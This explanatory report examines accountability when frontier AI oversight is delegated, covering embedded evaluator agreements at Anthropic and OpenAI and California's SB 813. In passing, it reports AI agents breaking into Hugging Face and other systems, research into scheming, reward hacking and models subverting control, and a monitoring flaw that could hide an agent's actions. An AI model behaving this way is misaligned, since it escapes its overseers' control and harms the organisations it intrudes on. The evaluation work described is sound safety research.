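# Accountability when oversight of frontier AI is delegated to coalitions or outside evaluators

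## What does accountability mean when oversight of AI is delegated?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests those models or examines the developer's safety practices. It may try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), measure its abilities on standard sets of tasks (benchmarking), or read internal records and interview employees to check whether the company keeps its own safety promises. Some evaluators are nonprofits, others are commercial firms, and several governments run institutes that do similar work.

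Developers test their own models too, but outsiders have little reason to take the results on trust. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) is an account of a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Publishing everything would not settle the matter. Many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, argue Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so somebody has to see them in private and report a conclusion that others can rely on. They would also rather not depend on governments alone for the expertise, staff and speed that the work takes. (Some of these authors work at evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in the answer.)

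*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a larger role for the state. It compares nine auditing regimes, including aircraft certification and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. On that basis, it recommends that public bodies join directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, and leave audits of governance and security to private auditors under public oversight. The comparison describes who audits what in each industry but does not measure which arrangement catches more faults.

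On either view, an outside party may do the work on someone else's authority. Here, the authoriser is the body that confers the authority, the delegate is the party that receives it, and the execution is the delegate's methods, staffing, judgements and reports. A body can take part in an evaluation without controlling its execution. When Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international test of AI agents in 2025, its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran any of the models; Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. The paper calls this a "control gap", in which an actor contributes to an evaluation but lacks authority over its priorities, methods and publication. An authoriser can be in much the same position if it confers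 the power to test but keeps little say over the testing.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum can question it and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences, good or bad. People also use the word for almost anything good about an institution, such as openness, fairness, efficiency or a sense of duty, but Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough for a researcher to establish whether an arrangement qualifies.

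Posting a safety report on its website makes a developer transparent, which helps, but it does not meet this definition of accountability because no particular body has to question the developer about the report. Consultation does not qualify either, because it comes before a decision and an account comes after. Bovens also separates accountability from control, since orders, budgets and regulations steer conduct without requiring anyone to explain it.

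Scholars dispute whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it an actor merely volunteers information. The consequences may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and may come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste but not stop it, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens also accepts that an obligation can be self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, though elsewhere he insists that the actor must not be "at liberty to provide any account whatsoever". These two remarks make it hard to classify a developer that invites evaluators in and can dismiss them.

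Much like an ombudsman, an evaluator can expose a fault at a developer but usually cannot compel a repair, so its findings matter only as far as somebody with power acts on them. The evaluator must also answer for its own conduct, including which tests it ran, what it missed and who paid. Bovens noticed the same dual role in government, where a minister holds civil servants to account and must answer to parliament. Whether the developer answers for its model is therefore a separate question from whether the evaluator answers for its evaluation. To hold evaluators to account, Brundage and colleagues call for an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that would work to government-approved standards and have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

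### Answering to whom?

Bovens's definition leaves open who is entitled to act as the forum. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two rival answers from political theory. On the delegation model, those who wield power answer to the people who entrusted them with it, while on the participation model they answer to the people their decisions affect. Elections in a democracy satisfy both models, because the voters are also the governed. Beyond the nation-state, those who entrust power and those affected by it can be different people. Officials of the World Bank answer to the states that set it up and fund it, and by that standard the Bank is quite accountable. Its critics point out that it does not answer to the poor people who live with its projects. Both sides can value accountability and still disagree about whether the Bank is accountable,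 because they have different forums in mind.

Delegated oversight of AI has the same split. An evaluator may give a full and honest account to the company or agency that engaged it and owe nothing to a person the model harms. But the participation model is also difficult to apply. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough to confer a say, everyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC. People in most countries use or feel the effects of frontier models, and no institution defines them as a public. The delegation model does not cover everyone either, because nobody delegated power to multinational firms, including frontier developers. There may be no original grant of power to revoke, only laws and bargains that came later.

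Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms already used in world politics. Four rely on delegation: superiors discipline subordinates, states supervise the organisations they created, funders withhold money, and courts apply law. The other three work through markets, peers and public reputation. All seven apply after the fact, although the prospect of a sanction may change conduct beforehand.

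### Why an authoriser might keep its hands off

An overseer can gain authority over an AI developer in four ways. The developer can invite an evaluator in by contract and set the terms, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A legislature can pass a statute that grants the power to inspect or obliges developers to submit to inspection. A public agency can choose or accredit the body that will do the work. A coalition of states or companies can pool its authority and entrust the task to a member or a joint body. The UN Security Council's practice of authorising states to use force is an analogy for this last route, though how far it applies to AI needs testing.

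When an evaluator works under contract, its authoriser is the company it examines, so answering to the authoriser means answering to that company. Stein and colleagues expect private auditors chosen by the audited firm to be lenient in the hope of further work, and auditors appointed by a public body to compete on quality for the same reason. They present these as idealised types, and add that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting services.

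Those who confer authority on an overseer differ in how much control they keep over it. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2015) distinguishes delegation, which rests on hard, contract-like control of an agent, from orchestration, in which a governor enlists a willing, like-minded body and can influence it only by soft means such as money, information and endorsement. Trusteeship is a third possibility. Grant and Keohane's example is the judge, who receives power from others but has a duty to follow the law even when it conflicts with their wishes.

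| Arrangement | Can the authoriser withdraw the authority? | Can the authoriser give orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes | Yes |
| Trusteeship | Not readily; the trustee usually holds it for a fixed term or purpose | No; the trustee follows the duties of the office |
| Orchestration | No, because the intermediary acts on its own authority; the authoriser can withdraw only its support | No; the authoriser can persuade and assist |

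Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl argue that an authoriser, or "governor", does not always prefer the tightest control, because it must trade control against the outside body's competence or willingness to do the work. They call this the "governor's dilemma". A governor turns to an outside body because that body has something the governor lacks, perhaps skill or public trust. Those assets give the outside body leverage, and tight control tends to damage them. An evaluator that must clear every test with the developer loses the credibility that made it worth inviting. An agency that prescribes each test in a rulebook ends up with outdated tests, and good evaluators may decline to work under it. Under looser control, however, the outside body can do careless work or favour the developer.

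Light control may therefore be a sensible choice by the authoriser rather than a sign of negligence. But the dilemma does not justify light accountability, which Bovens separates from control. An authoriser that gives no orders can still demand reasons afterwards and act on the answer. Judges work under roughly this arrangement. Evaluators would probably reply that it has its own drawback, because the threat of ruinous liability for a missed danger could drive competent people away just as surely as micromanagement would.

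Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which legal safe harbours protect auditors only while they follow established good practice.

### Many hands

A forum that wants an explanation still has to work out whom to ask. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone equally, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

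Thompson wrote about government departments, where the people involved all belong to one organisation. Delegated oversight spreads them over several, each with its own lawyers. His later *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) rejects an excuse common in such settings: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for the next, and then nobody is responsible. He also advises forums to describe the failure narrowly. For example, nobody in particular may have caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but somebody skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well.

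He concedes, however, that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of the faults attributable to its members. He proposes naming overseers in advance, with the specific duty of watching for structural defects and correcting them, so that after the next failure it is clear who should have acted. These overseers need to be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which comes largely from experience and friendships within the organisation. An evaluator working inside a developer would face this conflict daily.

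### Where the gaps open

An accountability gap is a harm or failure that no actor has to answer for before a forum that can impose consequences. A hypothetical case shows how one can arise even when nobody lies.

A public agency places an evaluator on its list of approved bodies. A developer hires the evaluator for three weeks to find out whether a new model would help criminals attack computer networks. The evaluator reports that it would not help them much. The developer removes some passages from the report as confidential, publishes the rest and releases the model. Four months later, criminals connect the model to software tools that the evaluator never saw and shut down a hospital's records for a week, and several patients come to harm. The developer, the evaluator and the agency each respond with a true statement. The developer says that independent experts cleared the model. The evaluator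 says that it tested what it received in the time it had, and that the developer removed the passage of its report that listed the limits. The agency says that it approves evaluators, not models.

Part of the problem was a mandate that was vague before testing began. Nobody had settled what "cleared" meant, which uses it covered, or when it would expire. Without a standard, a forum cannot tell whether a failure came from a bad evaluation or bad luck. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail. Under such a rule, the new software tools might have voided the clearance, and a forum could have asked Thompson's narrow question of who had the duty to order a new test.

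Accountability is weaker still when the public cannot see how an audit was carried out. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the invented case, the public saw only an edited version of the judgement. The developer had a redaction right, a contractual right to remove specified information from the evaluator's report, and did not need to abuse that right to remove the crucial sentence. Real contracts could allow similar problems. Brundage and colleagues report that the public can rarely see the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

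Then there may be no forum with power. Journalists can question all three parties but cannot compel any of them. The agency could remove the evaluator from its list if its rules treat a missed danger as grounds for removal, but it has no power over the developer. Adding forums does not necessarily help. Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation faces several forums that each apply different criteria. Each forum might leave the hard case to another. The article *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* reduces accountability to two conditions, that those who hold others to account have information and that they can impose sanctions. Publishing the full report would meet the first condition but would not give anyone the ability to impose sanctions.

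The patients also lack a remedy. They signed no contract with the developer, the evaluator or the agency, and whether a court would hear their claim depends on local law. Suppose the agency obtained the unedited report, questioned the evaluator and removed it from the list. Under the delegation model, accountability would have worked well because the evaluator answered to the body that approved it, even though the patients would have received no explanation or compensation.

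## What can the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI do, and to whom do they answer?

No public agency approved the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let into their offices in autumn 2026, unlike the evaluator in the invented hospital case. Each company chose its own evaluators and admitted them by contract, so the company being examined also authorises the examination. The terms an evaluator negotiated largely determine what it may look at and what it may tell the public.

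Contracts like these existed before evaluators worked inside the companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts for testing models before release. Evaluators had to submit anything they wanted to publish and wait for written approval. OpenAI defined its confidential information to include the evaluator's work product and the terms of the contract. The company said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay every evaluator, though some declined, and said no payment depended on the result.

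METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures AI models' capabilities and risks, still worked under similar terms the following summer. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, with a note warning readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer, on internal systems. They can study how the developer trained a model and how the developer's employees use it, neither of which is visible to someone who can only send questions to the finished model.

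### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026, in an essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, matched the pledge the same day. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes him as offering "employee-like access". Both men were under pressure because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer and Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

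The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. In it, President Trump encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. The Accord is voluntary, so it gives no evaluator a right to enter a company, and the word "partner" seems to let each company choose its evaluator. CNBC noted that nobody had yet settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see, or how they would report.

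OpenAI later cited the Accord as a reason for its evaluator programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls". That is a smaller commitment than Altman's, since an evaluator could assess safety controls with far less access than an employee has. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI mentioned the Accord but not the September pledge, and suspects a retreat.

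Without a law or detailed agreement to rely on, the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate. Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets. Reuters's follow-up, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cited a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said the two sides kept clashing because the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can be the same information a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

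The companies also worried that evaluators' staff might carry secrets to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, another Reuters story, published in The Straits Times. That fear is reasonable, since a few details about how a company trains its models could be worth a lot to a competitor. It justifies removing those details from a report, but not giving companies the power to approve the report's conclusions. The contracts signed that autumn partly separate the two.

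### Anthropic's three tiers

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a for-profit consultancy. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

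A group of evaluators objected to this kind of relationship in an open letter. They argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. A consultancy that sells other services alongside the lab has more than its evaluation fee to lose by writing a harsh report. (The signatories are evaluators themselves, and the rule they propose would favour those without such ties.)

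Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own way, which avoids the conflict of interest but may not fund much evaluation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators need "a viable business model", and a ban on commercial ties would not provide one.

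On 15 October Anthropic described three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far.

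Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend).

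CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News reports that Anthropic may ask METR to remove them from a report. The difference matters less for customer data than for the other two. Details of a model's architecture could affect how far anyone can trust its visible reasoning. Legal privilege could limit METR's oversight more, because companies often ask lawyers to investigate serious incidents, and METR might then be unable to see the lawyers' findings.

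Anthropic cannot veto what METR concludes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing information. In the hospital case, the developer cut a passage on limits. Such a passage would not obviously fall within any of the permitted categories, and METR could complain if Anthropic removed one.

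Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The evaluators do have a desk and a laptop inside the company, but they lack a regulator's authority. A bank cannot replace inspectors it dislikes, because the regulator sends them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms voluntarily.

### OpenAI's four pilots

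OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a different job.

A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the mechanisms meant to control them. The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what Apollo will get: relevant code and datasets, the results of training runs with the available reasoning traces and rewards, and the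 ability to query intermediate versions of a model. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

METR will carry out a narrow assessment, looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. The parties have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models, but have not agreed what it will cover.

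*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training. They want to know how well those tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by exploiting the scoring. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with records of earlier tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. Transluce can ask for more during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Afterward, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and what difference the refusals made.

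Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help to fix undesired behaviour. OpenAI says the main audience for this work is its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and the description supports him. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is badly placed to judge them independently because it helps to fix them.

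Critics quickly compared the four agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. None of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. He is still glad the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

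OpenAI defends this as a beginning. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Neither claimed that the assessors have employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

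The critics are right about access. Anthropic's terms with METR also make it harder to argue that OpenAI went as far as any company safely could. But Anthropic doesn't always give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI does. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI.

The evaluators had written down what they wanted before most of these contracts existed. In its October proposals, METR said that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Anthropic gave METR something close to that. OpenAI gave it one training run to assess, and acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which envisaged a broad survey of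 misalignment. METR had also asked to study internal incidents. Because the first assessment covers only the selected run, METR could do it very well and still learn nothing about a failure elsewhere.

Apollo Research came closer to getting what it wanted, at least on the technical side. It argues that testing a finished model is not enough to assess the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It wants outsiders to examine the later stages of training as well, including intermediate versions, reward signals, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. The pilot covered much of this, including records of how OpenAI intervened in training, but Apollo got much less freedom in dealing with people.

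### What can an employee tell an evaluator?

An employee may know what a company failed to record in its logs and datasets, or which of 10,000 files is worth opening. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. METR accordingly proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more limited. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak with, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from a discussion with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

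Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for two weeks because it slowed down training. Apollo can search the records available to it, and if it finds evidence, it can report the shutdown. If it finds none, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers that it asked, that OpenAI refused, and how the refusal limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. If she was never on the approved list, OpenAI should have known about the conversation before she disclosed the shutdown.

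There is a case for attestation, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of what happened, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer that others can later hold against it. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The problem is combining attestation with approved contacts. With attestation alone, an evaluator could hear everything and publish with care, but when the company also controls the conversations, the evaluator may never learn what it should have asked about.

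Employees have another reason to be cautious. A few weeks before the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed that characterisation and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

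Both accounts may be partly true. A message to an evaluator can contain sensitive information, and a company can enforce a legitimate policy in a way that scares staff away from conversations the policy allows. Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Balesni's report of fear among the staff is plausible, but it is second-hand and comes from someone in dispute with the company. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, so they were among the OpenAI staff with the most experience of working with an outside investigation.

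Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he watched external auditors bargain over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these conversations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise, and by his account nobody had a good answer. All three dismissed researchers regard the November terms as a step back from that promise, and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

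Anthropic has told its staff to treat METR's people much like colleagues, which suggests the opposite. But the instruction will matter only if employees who pass on embarrassing information do not suffer for it, and that will take time to find out.

### What can an evaluator tell the public?

In 2026, evaluators gained more in this area than in any other. Under the terms that OpenAI published in excerpts in 2025, an evaluator could publish only with the company's written approval. A pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026 gave METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, unusually deep access to OpenAI's code, documents and some technical staff. Each group sent one researcher. The groups produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

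By November, Apollo had secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which allow it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them. Transluce has similar rights, and also promises to document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions.

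An evaluator's right to describe a redaction does not let readers see the removed evidence. They might learn that Apollo considers a safeguard weak and that OpenAI removed the reason, but they would have to trust Apollo. This is still better than before, when they could not tell whether an edited report was missing a trade secret or its main finding.

The restriction on publishing findings about non-public models has barely changed. The 2025 excerpts classed such a model's outputs as confidential, along with anything an evaluator discovered by using it. Transluce's agreement still prevents it from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face breach involved OpenAI's internal agents, so the public has reason to care about models it cannot use. If Transluce finds a serious problem in such a model, it can tell OpenAI and OpenAI's overseers but not members of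 the public whom the model might affect.

### Who has to act on a finding?

The table compares the three best-documented arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | METR reports on risks, incidents and practices, within the access Anthropic grants | Both agree on it in advance: four claims, specific models and set periods | Both agree on it in advance; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
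| Who pays? | Probably METR; Anthropic discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funds | Unclear; OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment to every assessor | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who can end it? | Presumably either side, since the arrangement is voluntary | It runs for four months; an extension would need OpenAI's consent | It runs for six weeks; both sides intend a follow-up in early 2027 |
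| Who may publish? | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on attestation | Transluce, subject to redactions, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Who must act on a finding? | No reported duty | No reported duty | No duty among the published terms; a board committee receives the full findings |

The board committee in the last column, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is the closest thing in these contracts to a forum in Bovens's sense. Transluce describes it as an independent oversight committee, and it will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce starts with its contact at the company and can then escalate to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly.

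An evaluator can therefore take a grievance to the committee, and the company's managers cannot keep a bad result from the people who oversee them. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and the published terms do not require it to respond to Transluce, explain itself to the public or order a fix. If it read an alarming report and did nothing, outsiders might not find out, particularly if the report concerned a model used only inside the company.

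In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. That is a good response, and it suggests that a developer will often fix what an evaluator finds without being forced to. However, the evaluators had not verified the fixes, and a developer has less reason to cooperate when the remedy is delaying a profitable model than when it is fixing code.

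Bovens left open whether a self-imposed obligation can count as accountability. These contracts suggest that it can, temporarily and in part. While the agreements last, Anthropic has given up the freedom to suppress METR findings it dislikes, and OpenAI has given up the freedom to withhold information from Apollo merely because it looks bad. Both companies regain that freedom when the agreements end, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back knows this. Transluce expects to do a follow-up of about eight weeks with broader access, but it and OpenAI have yet to finalise the terms. It will therefore be writing its first report on OpenAI while OpenAI decides how much to show it next.

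The evaluators themselves are even less accountable. They must keep the company's information confidential and follow its security rules, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are commonly used to limit how quickly people can move between an examiner and the firms it examines. Apollo Research's norm is that anyone with a financial interest in an organisation takes no part in evaluating it. These rules address individuals' conflicts of interest, so they would not have satisfied the signatories of the open letter, who were worried about the business interests of whole organisations.

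Conflict-of-interest rules also don't show whether an evaluator did competent work. If Apollo missed a sign of subversion that a careful team would have caught, OpenAI could decline to hire it again, and other researchers could criticise whatever Apollo had published. But OpenAI would have the fullest view of the mistake, and might be content with a reassuring report.

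## How do laws license private auditors of frontier AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside evaluators voluntarily, but a statute can make audits mandatory. A complete scheme also has a public body that decides who is qualified to audit. The developer hires an approved auditor, and an official with authority over the developer can act on the auditor's report.

No American law yet contains every step. California is setting up two ways of admitting auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois requires an annual audit but appears to let the developer choose an unlicensed auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, contains every step but has not passed.

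### Regulatory markets

Much of the theory comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They sketched it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, governments would require AI companies to buy regulation from a private regulator, either a business or a nonprofit. Several regulators would compete for customers, and governments would license and supervise them but would not write the detailed rules for AI companies.

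Under this plan, the government sets the goals and the private regulator works out the methods. In banking, for example, a government might set a numerical threshold for consumers' access to credit that licensed regulators would have to meet. Ordinary performance-based regulation also sets goals, but it lets each company decide how to meet them. Hadfield and Clark would give that decision to a private regulator that is independent of the company and supervised by the state.

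One worry is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would not compete on the quality of their regulation, because each would have to achieve the outcomes the government sets to get and keep a licence. They accept that this works only if the government can tell when a regulator has fallen short, and say that governments would need enough technical expertise to judge the outcomes and make the threat of losing a licence realistic.

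Judging auditors by results is harder for frontier AI than for bank lending. A government can count loans every quarter, but it can't count the catastrophes that an auditor prevented. A careless auditor might keep a clean record for years because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. The licensing agency would have to examine auditors' methods or repeat some of their tests, and would then need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from the auditors.

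*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes licensed private bodies that developers can choose to join. As an incentive, developers that opt in and earn a certificate would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from some legal liability. The private body could revoke this protection if a developer stopped complying. The paper also proposes that these bodies work across state lines, so that developers don't face a different regime in each state.

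### California's two laws

The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 had the state's Attorney General designate private regulators, for renewable three-year terms, to set safety standards and certify models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers in lawsuits over certified models. By January 2026, the bill included a new state commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names the advocacy group Fathom as the bill's source.

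Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final law omits the commission and the liability defence from earlier versions. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations" (verifiers). Applicants must show their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and can reach conclusions free of the developer's control. A developer may pay a verifier at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

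The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. It has to consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on a verifier's competence. In the hospital case, the agency might have used this last ground against an evaluator that missed an obvious danger.

Each verifier will send an annual report to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers the verifier's standards, methods, governance and funding. It does not have to include the verifier's findings about any developer, so legislators may not learn anything about particular models from these reports.

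SB 813 explicitly says that developers do not have to hire a verifier. The early draft offered protection from liability, but the signed law provides that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer could show a jury that it had its model audited and still lose. The audit might also help the plaintiff if it found a fault that the developer then ignored.

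This is better than the draft for people injured by a model, because a certificate from an auditor the developer chose cannot defeat their claim. But it removes the main reward the voluntary version of the theory offers developers for taking part. Some developers will want an audit anyway, to reassure customers or to have evidence for court, but a developer with something to hide can stay out.

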